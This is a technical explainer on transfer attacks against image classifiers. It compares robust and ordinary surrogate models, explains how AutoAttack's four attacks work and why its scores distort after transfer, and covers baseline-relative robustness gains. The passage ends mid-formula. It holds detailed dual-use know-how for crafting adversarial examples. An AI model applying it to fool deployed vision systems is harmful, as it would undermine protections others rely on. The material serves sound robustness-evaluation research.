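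A third factor is the smoothness of the surrogate. If its gradient changes direction abruptly between nearby points, PGD can exploit quirks that no other model has. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates that combine smoothness with gradient similarity to the target. Smoothness is easier to arrange, because penalising large gradients in training generally improves it. Similarity to an unknown target is impossible to measure, so the paper compares surrogates with one another and uses the triangle inequality for angles to extend its conclusions to other architectures.

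That inequality is weak support here. Cosines of 0.185 and 0.024 correspond to angles of about 79° and 89°. If one surrogate is at 79° to a second, and the second is at 89° to the target, the first could be at any angle from about 9° to 168° to the target. The resulting surrogates did transfer better in tests across architectures, which is better evidence.

Early stopping also helps. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred much better from surrogates whose training stopped early than from more fully trained ones. This fits Papernot's finding that a mediocre copy can be good enough for an attack.

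Djilani and colleagues object that researchers tested most of these theories under easy conditions, with large budgets, small networks or undefended targets. The original evidence for gradient similarity, for instance, came from one-step attacks on handwritten digits. Adversarial training allows a harder test. It should teach a network to rely less on non-robust features, so an attack that exploits those features on an ordinary surrogate should mostly fail against a robust target, and a robust surrogate should work better.

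### Do robust surrogates work better against robust targets?

Djilani and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They ran eleven attacks on 5,000 photographs, first with ordinary surrogates and then with adversarially trained ones. For the nine attacks that use a single surrogate, both versions had the same architecture, a wide ResNet with 101 layers. The four robust targets ranged from a small ResNet-18 to Swin-L, a large transformer that ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet list.

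Robust surrogates raised the average success rate against these targets from 1.5% to 7.9%. The gain was smallest, at 4.0 percentage points, for a target that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Ordinary surrogates already had some success against that target, presumably because of its ordinary network.

The largest gain against Swin-L came from BASES, a hybrid attack that combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to adjust how much each one counts. With robust surrogates, its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller version of the target trained with the same recipe. But BASES also improved from 2.36% to 11.95% against the robust ResNet-18, which has a different design and training recipe, so the similarity between Swin-B and Swin-L is probably not the main reason for the gain.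 Even the improved attack is far from strong, since AutoAttack with access to Swin-L's weights succeeded on 26% of the photographs.

A robust surrogate seems to lose its advantage when it loses its robustness. One of the attacks, LGV, first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. This unintentionally destroyed the surrogate's robustness, and all ten copies that Djilani and colleagues checked had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. GHOST, an attack that makes random variants of the same network without retraining it, produced variants that kept an average of 51.54%. Starting from the robust surrogate instead of the ordinary one increased GHOST's success rate against Swin-L from 0.53% to 8.16%, but LGV's only from 1.10% to 1.57%.

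The researchers also compared the gradients directly. They computed the gradient of each surrogate and each target on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the cosine for every pair. The gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes are very different. The first-order account predicts this result, but this is not a complete test of it, because the gradients were computed at the original photographs and most of the attacks take several steps away from them.

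Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a much larger effect. They used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained (robust) version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with MIG, a variant of PGD, at a budget of 16/255. The robust targets averaged 48.09% accuracy when the surrogates were ordinary and 13.16% when the surrogates were robust. In all 32 pairs, the robust version of the surrogate lowered the target's accuracy more than the ordinary version did.

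However, the networks in that experiment were only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them against changes of up to 2/255 and then attacked them with changes eight times as large. Even at 5/255, 20 steps of white-box PGD brought all of their robust networks below 13% accuracy. The result shows that the attack transfers well between such networks, but it is weak evidence about targets that would withstand a white-box attack at the same budget.

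Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using 4/255 in their main tests. They also count only photographs that every model compared labels correctly before the attack. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. PGD examples transferred between four robust classifiers of different designs succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, close to the 7.9% in Djilani's experiment. OPS, a recent attack designed to transfer well, did no better between these robust classifiers (5.9%). It did beat PGD, 14.3% to 2.8%, when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the targets were ordinary networks of other designs.

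Wang and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers share sensitivities that even a simple attack can exploit. To measure this, they mark each colour value in a picture as +1 or −1 by the sign of its gradient, or as 0 if the gradient is negligible. The cosine between the resulting maps for two models is clearly positive when both are robust and close to zero for all other pairs. They found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures, where attacks transferred between robust image encoders 6.0–11.8% of the time, but from an ordinary encoder to a robust one at most 0.6%.

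The claim in the paper's subtitle that one breach "exposes the family" seems too strong for classifiers. At a success rate of 5.8%, the other robust classifiers still resisted most of the attacks, and PGD fooled even its own surrogate only 14–42% of the time. Wang and colleagues present the wider danger as a possible result of better attacks.

### Robust surrogates against ordinary targets

All three studies find that a robust surrogate works better against a robust target, but they disagree about ordinary targets. In Djilani's experiment, robust surrogates did worse with all eleven attacks, by 35.19 percentage points on average. BASES, for example, fell from 81.08% to 17.94%. In Awad's experiment, robust surrogates did better, reducing the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.58%, while ordinary surrogates reduced it to 32.88%.

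The figures in the table are success rates, except for Awad's, which are the share of the targets' clean accuracy that the attack removed.

| Surrogate → target | Djilani and colleagues, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 16/255 | Awad and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary → robust | 1.5% | 0.4% | – | 25% |
| robust → robust | 7.9% | 5.8% | 37.2% | 80% |
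| ordinary → ordinary | 60.1% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 58% |
| robust → ordinary | 24.9% | 5.6% | 78.5% | 66% |

The Wang columns are only a rough guide because the rows use different pairs of models. The surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50 for the 6.2% figure and a robust Swin-B for the 78.5% figure.

The budget probably explains part of the disagreement. When Awad and colleagues examined which parts of an ostrich photograph their networks relied on, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Such examples are only illustrative, but they suggest why robust surrogates might need a large budget. Altering a bird's apparent shape takes a bigger change than altering a faint texture. If the budget allows that change, it can also fool ordinary networks, which presumably use shape to some extent. Wang and colleagues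 tested the same image encoders at both budgets, and attacks from the robust encoders fooled the ordinary one at most 2.4% of the time at 4/255 but 28–31% of the time at 16/255. They are still wary of results at the larger budget, because such a large change may simply damage the picture, causing many models to fail without sharing any particular weakness.

Similar architectures may explain another part. Djilani's experiment had one ordinary target, a ResNet-50, and one ordinary surrogate, also a ResNet. In Awad's data, the ordinary version of the surrogate did better than the robust one in only 5 of the 32 pairs with ordinary targets. In three of those five, the surrogate and target were different sizes of the same design, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. So an attacker who can guess the design of an ordinary target may be better off with an ordinary surrogate of the same design.

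The degree of robustness may matter too. Awad's surrogates were mildly robust, and Djilani's came from much stronger training. The two experiments also differ in budget and architecture, so comparing them does not show how much each factor contributes.

Architecture still affects how well attacks transfer when both models are robust. In Awad's data, robust convolutional targets averaged 9.0% accuracy when the surrogate was also a robust convolutional network, but 23.8% when it was a small robust transformer. A surrogate that matches only the target's robust training therefore may not produce the strongest attack.

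### When a low transfer rate is misleading

If few adversarial examples transfer, the target may be robust, or the surrogate may be a poor match. Wang and colleagues give a clear example of the second case in their tests of purifiers, defences that clean a picture before passing it to the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the picture. Others use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add noise and then remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes.

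In one test, the target was an ordinary ResNet-50 behind DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier. The attacker crafted examples on the same ResNet-50 behind a different purifier. With a blurring filter as that purifier, the attack succeeded 7.4% of the time. DiffPure already caused errors on 4.8% of the unaltered photographs, so the attack seemed to achieve almost nothing. With DDIM, a lightweight diffusion purifier, the attack succeeded 63.6% of the time at the same budget of 4/255.

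The pattern also held on average across eight purifiers. PGD on the bare classifier succeeded 16.5% of the time, while the attack through DDIM succeeded 79.5%. These rates are probably higher than a model thief could expect, because the attacker had the exact weights of the classifier behind the purifier. But the attacker had those weights for every surrogate in the test, so they don't explain the gap between surrogates.

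The same mistake is possible with adversarially trained targets. Someone who tested Swin-L only with BASES and ordinary surrogates would have reported a success rate of 1.26%, a tenth of the rate with robust surrogates. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network also looked far more robust when the surrogate had only ordinary training.

A tester who has the target's weights can check for a poor match as Wang and colleagues do, by dividing the transfer attack's success rate by that of the same attack run directly on the target. Examples from a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ViT-B (another transformer) 13.6% of the time, and a direct attack on the ViT-B succeeded 42.0% of the time, for a ratio of about 0.32. Examples from the ViT-B fooled a robust ConvNeXt-B 1.6% of the time, and the direct attack succeeded 14.2% of the time. The transfer rate was low partly because the ConvNeXt-B is more resistant, but the ratio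 of 0.11 also indicates a worse match. If the direct attack is weak, for instance because of gradient masking, the ratio can make a surrogate look better than it is.

Without the weights, the tester can only try a range of surrogates. At least one should be trained the way the target is thought to have been, ideally with a similar architecture. Djilani and colleagues also recommend measuring the surrogate's robustness before crafting examples, a check that would have revealed the problem with LGV.

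These precautions matter even more for surrogates stolen by querying the target, which none of the three studies used. A copy trained to match a robust target's answers doesn't necessarily learn to resist small input changes. It may behave like an ordinary network, in which case its adversarial examples may rarely fool the target. A tester should therefore repeat the attack with an adversarially trained copy before attributing a low success rate to the target's robustness.

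## What does AutoAttack test, and what changes when it runs on a surrogate?

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. The tester supplies only a model, a set of correctly labelled images and a limit on how much each image may be changed. Three of the four attacks need the model's gradients, which a black-box target doesn't provide. The tester can still run AutoAttack on a surrogate and send the resulting images to the target, but the score then also depends on how well the attacks transfer between the two models.

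### The four attacks

The standard version runs the attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE), for 100 steps;
2. Auto-PGD on a loss called the difference-of-logits ratio (APGD-T), for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes;
3. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes;
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

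Auto-PGD differs from plain PGD mainly in its step size. In plain PGD the tester fixes the step in advance, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. It reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step if either

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or
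- the last review left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

At the first review, for example, the step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. It therefore explores the budget with large steps early on, then refines the best result with smaller ones. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement.

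The second change is the loss. If a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog", 1 for "deer" and −2 for "ship", the probability of "cat" is 0.875, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.875, or about 0.13. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the label the network gives any picture, but it reduces the probability of "dog" to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the network can look robust simply because its logits are large.

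The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) avoids this problem:

DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat, DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. With the logits multiplied by 100 it is −200/500, which is still −0.4. If an attack changes the logits to 4, 5, 1 and −2, DLR rises to −(4 − 5)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. The ratio is positive only when the label is wrong.

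APGD-T uses a version of the ratio that aims at one particular wrong class t:

targeted DLR = − (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With "dog" as the target, the original logits give −2/6.5, or about −0.31. The targeted loss needs a new denominator because the old one would give −(6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = −1 when the target is the third-ranked class. The result would be −1 for any logits in that order, and a constant loss has no useful gradient. The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. AutoAttack switched to targeted attacks in August 2020, according to the software's documentation (Croce and Hein, *AutoAttack*, 2020). Targeting each class separately can make the attack much stronger. One network kept 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one.

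The loss seems to matter more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy across 43 networks was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, while PGD looks for the largest loss within the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as flat. If the correct class leads by m, and the absolute values in the gradient of that lead add up to s, every number in the picture has to move by about m/s to reach the boundary. A lead of 2 and a sum of 100 give 0.02, or about 5/255. FAB steps slightly further than this and checks the label. In Torchattacks, a public library of attack code, if the label is wrong, FAB saves the picture if its change is the smallest so far. Whether or not it saves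 the picture, it then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and tries again. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the budget.

Square Attack ignores gradients altogether, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them.

### How the ensemble scores a model

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks fools the model on it. To save time, the software runs each attack only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's study.

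| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Alternative training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
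| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first network, the ensemble is barely stronger than APGD-T alone. It needs several kinds of attack because some fail on the other networks. APGD-CE failed almost entirely against the network with the alternative loss, and FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any picture. That network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes, and gradients predict those changes poorly. APGD-T had the mildest failures and was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack.

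The study covered 49 networks from recent defence papers, mostly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper, which used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The study also tested nine randomised defences, whose answers to the same picture can vary, using a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

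These results are strong evidence that testing in 2020 was poor, but weaker evidence that AutoAttack's figures are close to the true values, because AutoAttack was mostly compared with tests that had already failed.

### RobustBench's rules, flags and leaders

RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test in October 2020. Croce and colleagues run it themselves on each submitted model, with full access to the weights, and admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

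- Their gradients are generally not zero. Some defences round the input to a few levels, which makes the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust.
- They give the same output every time. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it even changes what robust accuracy means, because the same picture may be right on one run and wrong on the next.
- They do not solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

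The benchmark's rules exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues accept this because they know of no standard test that is reliable for these defences. So a good AutoAttack score for a randomised defence, for example, lacks the support that the benchmark gives to the scores it lists.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three conditions. The software therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached, because such a drop suggests gradient masking. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this check. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

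The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. These were some of the entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026:

| Rank | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | no |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to a similar network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | no |
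| 7 | MeanSparse, added to another network | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | no |
| 16 | Neural ODE block, added to an existing network | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | yes |
| 99 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% | unknown |

The model with the highest AutoAttack score ranks second because an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy by 2.18 points. Its defence, MeanSparse, adds a component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, and the adaptive attack replaced that component with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. The warning did not flag either MeanSparse entry, so a missing flag is weak reassurance, especially for a defence added to a trained network. On CIFAR-100, the leading model had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under the best known attack.

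The entry in 16th place is the most relevant to surrogates. It is a published network with an added block that solves a differential equation. RobustBench lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 66.58% for the published network and 71.28% with the block. Testers then ran Auto-PGD on the published network and sent the resulting adversarial images to the modified one. Together with AutoAttack, this transfer attack lowered the modified network's robust accuracy to 64.20%, below the published network's 66.58%. A surrogate can expose a weakness that AutoAttack misses when it runs directly on the target.

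### A guarantee for direct tests

When AutoAttack runs directly on a model, its accuracy figure cannot be higher than that of any of its four attacks. Take n test pictures. Let W be the set that the model mislabels before any attack, and let B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄ be the sets on which each attack produces an example that fools the model. Then

accuracy under attack k = 1 − |W ∪ Bₖ| / n

accuracy under AutoAttack = 1 − |W ∪ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄| / n

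where |·| is the number of pictures in a set. The second set contains the first whatever k is, so the accuracy under AutoAttack is at most the accuracy under attack k. Skipping pictures that an earlier attack has broken does not matter, because they are in the combined set already. The argument assumes that both lines use the same examples. A new run of Square Attack with different random squares might break a few other pictures.

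The guarantee does not cover plain PGD, which is not one of the four attacks, but AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD in practice. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Where a fixed step was clearly better, the full ensemble still reduced accuracy more than any version of PGD did.

### Why the guarantee fails after transfer

In the proof, the model used to check whether an example succeeds is also the model being scored, whereas a transfer attack checks success on the surrogate and scores the target. This matters because AutoAttack's software returns only one version of each picture, which depends on the surrogate's mistakes. The software starts with a copy of the original pictures, replaces a picture only when an attack fools the surrogate, and skips that picture in later attacks. It returns a picture unaltered if all four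 attacks fail to fool the surrogate, or if the surrogate mislabelled the original.

The attacks also differ in how far past the surrogate's boundary they go:

| Attack | When it stops | Result if it fools the surrogate | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | after a fixed number of steps | last picture | last picture |
| Auto-PGD, both versions | after all 100 steps | last picture that the surrogate mislabelled | original picture |
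| FAB | after all 100 steps | mislabelled picture with the smallest change | original picture |
| Square Attack | as soon as the surrogate mislabels the picture | that picture | original picture |

Auto-PGD continues past the surrogate's decision boundary, because the Torchattacks code keeps raising the loss after the first error and overwrites the saved image each time the surrogate is wrong again. FAB's examples lie just past the boundary, so they should transfer badly. Croce and Hein leave FAB out when they test randomised defences because even a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo its changes, and a target usually differs from a surrogate by much more than that. Square Attack falls between the two. It typically changes most colour values by the full budget, but the Torchattacks version stops modifying an image once the correct class no longer has the highest score, so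 the surrogate may be only barely wrong.

An example with three pictures shows how AutoAttack can transfer worse than plain PGD. The surrogate and the target both label all three correctly before the attack. The attacker runs each method on the surrogate and sends one version of each picture to the target.

| Picture | What AutoAttack returns | Surrogate on it | Target on it | Surrogate on PGD's picture | Target on PGD's picture |
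|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD-CE example | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | FAB example | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | original picture | right | right | right | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | **33%** | **67%** | **67%** | **0%** |

For picture 2, FAB finds a change that puts a wrong class ahead by 0.01 on the surrogate, but the target's boundary is slightly different, so the correct class still leads there. PGD fails to fool the surrogate, but it uses the whole budget and pushes the target over its own boundary. For picture 3, PGD reduces the correct class's lead from 5 to 1 on the surrogate and from 3 to −1 on the target, so it fools only the target. AutoAttack also fails on the surrogate, but it discards failed attempts and sends the original picture, which the target labels correctly. AutoAttack is therefore stronger than PGD on the surrogate but weaker on the target.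 A similar effect may explain a published case, discussed later, in which AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD.

AutoAttack can transfer worse than one of its own components. Suppose APGD-CE and APGD-T would both fool the surrogate on an image, but only the APGD-T example would fool the target. APGD-CE runs first and succeeds, so the target never receives the APGD-T example.

### How large the distortion can be

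The unaltered pictures set a floor under the target's score. AutoAttack alters only the pictures that the surrogate labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Their share is the surrogate's clean accuracy minus its accuracy under AutoAttack. The target's labels for all other pictures stay the same, so

target's accuracy after transfer ≥ target's clean accuracy − (surrogate's clean accuracy − surrogate's accuracy under AutoAttack)

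Suppose a tester uses the leading RobustBench model as a surrogate to attack the ordinary network at the bottom of the list. AutoAttack alters 93.68 − 73.71 = 19.97% of the pictures. Even if every altered picture fools the ordinary network, its accuracy is still at least 94.78 − 19.97 = 74.81%. It would appear more robust than the leader, although AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero when run on it directly. With a surrogate that matches the averages in Bunzel's survey (87.49% clean and 53.44% under AutoAttack), the ordinary network's minimum accuracy would be 60.73%.

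This complicates the earlier advice to try an adversarially trained surrogate, because the more attacks the surrogate withstands, the more original pictures the standard software returns. The tester could then mistake the surrogate's robustness for the target's. Plain PGD does not have this problem, because it returns an altered picture even if that picture fails to fool the surrogate.

With an ordinary surrogate the floor is much lower. If AutoAttack fooled DFME's CIFAR-10 copy on every picture it labels correctly (88.1%), the original classifier, at 95.5% clean accuracy, would still have at least 7.4% accuracy. However, a few steps of PGD are usually enough to fool an ordinary network on nearly every picture, so APGD-CE probably does the same, leaving few or no pictures for the other three attacks. The "AutoAttack" result is then in effect the result of APGD-CE alone, which may be better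 or worse than PGD's, depending on which examples happen to fool the target.

### Letting the target decide

A tester can avoid much of this by running the four attacks separately. AutoAttack's software has an option that runs each attack on the full set of pictures and returns its examples. The tester sends all four versions of each picture to the target and counts the picture as broken if any of them fools it. The proof above then applies, with the sets B₁ to B₄ defined by the target's errors, so the accuracy cannot be higher than under any one of the four transferred attacks.

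This still leaves the original picture wherever an attack failed on the surrogate. The Torchattacks code for Auto-PGD can instead return the picture with the highest loss, whether or not the surrogate mislabels it. Adding plain PGD as a fifth attack would serve the same purpose and ensure that the combined result is no weaker than PGD's. To model an attacker with only one try per picture, the tester should instead choose a single attack in advance and report its result on the target.

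Square Attack loses its role on a surrogate, even when the attacks are run separately. In a direct test, it queries the target and can find errors that gradient attacks miss because the gradients are misleading. On a surrogate, all of its queries, up to 5,000 per picture, go to the surrogate, and the target receives at most the final picture. Testing the target against a query attack therefore requires another run, on the target itself. The reliability warning also changes meaning, because it now compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks on the surrogate. It can reveal misleading gradients in the surrogate but not in the target.

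## How is a robustness gain over a baseline measured?

An accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a defended classifier scores 60%, the defence has achieved a lot if the undefended classifier scores 20% under the same attack, and almost nothing if it scores 58%. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, therefore score a defence by the difference:

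A = D − V

The robustness gain A is D − V, where D is the classifier's accuracy under attack with the defence and V (for "vanilla") is the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. If D is 60% and V is 20%, A is 40 percentage points. If A is negative, the classifier would do better under that attack without the defence.

### Nine defences, one test

Mahmood and his co-authors applied this measure to nine defences from 2018 or later. The undefended networks were a ResNet56 for CIFAR-10, with 92.78% clean accuracy, and a VGG16 for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes), with 93.56%.

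The main attacker sees only labels and holds 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures. The attack on each target has three steps:

1. Discard the original labels and replace them with the target's answers.
2. Train a small surrogate by Papernot's method for four rounds, doubling the set after each. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the last round uses 400,000.
3. Craft examples on the surrogate and send them to the target.

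The study used six methods to craft adversarial examples: FGSM, PGD, BIM, MIM, C&W and EAD. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM adds momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. C&W and EAD search for a small change that is just enough to fool the surrogate. Each method had a targeted version and an untargeted one, which accepts any wrong label. The published version of *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) gives perturbation budgets of 0.05 for CIFAR-10 (about 13/255) and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (about 26/255).

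The table shows the gains, in percentage points, under untargeted MIM when the attacker has all the training data. This was the most effective attack on the undefended networks, which scored 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10: gain | CIFAR-10: change in clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: gain | Fashion-MNIST: change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
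| Buffer Zones (BUZz-8) | eight networks must agree on the label | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| The Odds are Odd | adds noise to copies of the picture and looks for unusual shifts in the scores | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms (best version) | distorts the picture in several random ways | +18.4 | −17.7 | +30.6 | −15.4 |
| Feature Distillation | compresses the picture with a modified form of JPEG | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
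| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the picture with neural networks | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution Classifier | resizes the picture at random many times and classifies the spread of outputs | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Error Correcting Output Codes | several networks predict the bits of a code for each class | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| Ensemble Diversity | averages networks trained to differ in their second choices | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
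| k-winners-take-all | keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on each dataset against each of the twelve attacks. Buffer Zones was the only one to gain more than 25 points on both datasets. Each of its eight networks receives the picture after a different secret transformation. If the networks disagree, the defence flags the picture as adversarial, and the study counts this as a success.

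Flagging also deprives the attacker of training data. The surrogate has no "adversarial" class, so the attacker discards every picture the target flags. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether a surrogate also trained on the flags would do better, so the 66.7-point gain may be partly due to the attacker discarding useful data.

The low gains show that these versions of the defences failed, but not quite that the ideas behind them fail. The researchers had to rebuild Barrage of Random Transforms without the original code, and its inventors had tested it only on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. The 25-point threshold is a judgement. The researchers suggest it for an undefended accuracy of about 40%, and say that 10 points may be good if the undefended network scores 85%.

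### The same attacker for both models

D and V come from different targets, so the tester has to decide whether to train a new surrogate for each. The study also ran a "pure" attack, in which the attacker trains one surrogate on the original labels, never queries the target and sends the same altered pictures to every target. Under this attack, Ensemble Diversity and k-winners-take-all each gained 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but they lost 11.2 and 12.4 points when the attacker retrained the surrogate on each target's answers. Testing with only the fixed set of pictures would have missed these losses.

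Some testers craft the examples on the undefended network and then send them to the same network with a transformation in front. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a common way to test such defences. V is then accuracy under a white-box attack and D is accuracy under a transfer attack, so part of the gain comes from giving the attacker less access to the defended model. One defended network in the paper's tests lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples but had zero accuracy under a stronger attack.

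The same fault appears in comparisons between attacks. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge. When they gave an older attack the same knowledge, the claimed improvement no longer held. A test of a defence should give the attacker the same data, number of queries and computing time against both the defended model and the baseline.

### How the baseline limits the gain

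A gain can never exceed 100 − V. C&W, for example, left the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 98.6%, so no defence could gain more than 1.4 points. The share of training data in the attacker's hands has a similar effect:

| Attacker's share of training data | Undefended (V) | BUZz-8 (D) | BUZz-8 gain | Error correcting codes (D) | Error correcting codes gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% | +20.0 | 93.3% | +14.0 |
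| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% | +37.4 | 41.4% | −18.3 |
| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% | +52.1 | 28.1% | −14.5 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% | +55.0 | 22.9% | −16.3 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% | +66.7 | 22.9% | −3.0 |

The gain of BUZz-8 more than triples from top to bottom, although its accuracy falls by 6.7 points. All of the increase comes from the sharp drop in the undefended network's accuracy. The gain therefore depends on the attack and the baseline as much as on the defence, so papers should report D and V alongside it.

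The measured gain can be close to zero when the baseline is an earlier defence instead of an undefended model. Djilani and colleagues report that the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 87.39% of images without a defence and on 2.17% against a defence from 2020. That defence lowered the attack success rate by 85.2 percentage points, but a later one could lower it by at most another 2.17 points under the same attack.

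A direct test with AutoAttack leaves more room for gains. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 defence for CIFAR-10 with 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The RobustBench leader's 73.71% is a gain of 30.5 points over that defence and 73.71 points over an ordinary network, which scores zero. An ordinary network is a sensible baseline for a company that has no defence yet, but a claim of research progress needs the best earlier defence as its baseline.

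### Which pictures count

Accuracy under attack is usually defined as a share of all test pictures. The nine-defence study instead seems to count only pictures that the model labelled correctly before the attack, at least in its tests with retrained surrogates. It follows the set-up of *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which defines the success rate that way. The results fit this reading, since the network with Feature Distillation labels only 71.31% of clean pictures correctly but scores 95.8% under EAD, which would be nearly impossible if its earlier mistakes counted.

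Accuracy under the pure attack is apparently measured over every picture. In that setting, Feature Distillation scores 66.7% under EAD, a gain of −25.2 points instead of −2.9. EAD fools hardly any of the models, so most of that loss is accuracy the defence normally loses on clean pictures.

To convert the conditional figure to one for all pictures, we multiply it by clean accuracy. The 2019 paper combines both costs of a defence in one number:

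δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α)

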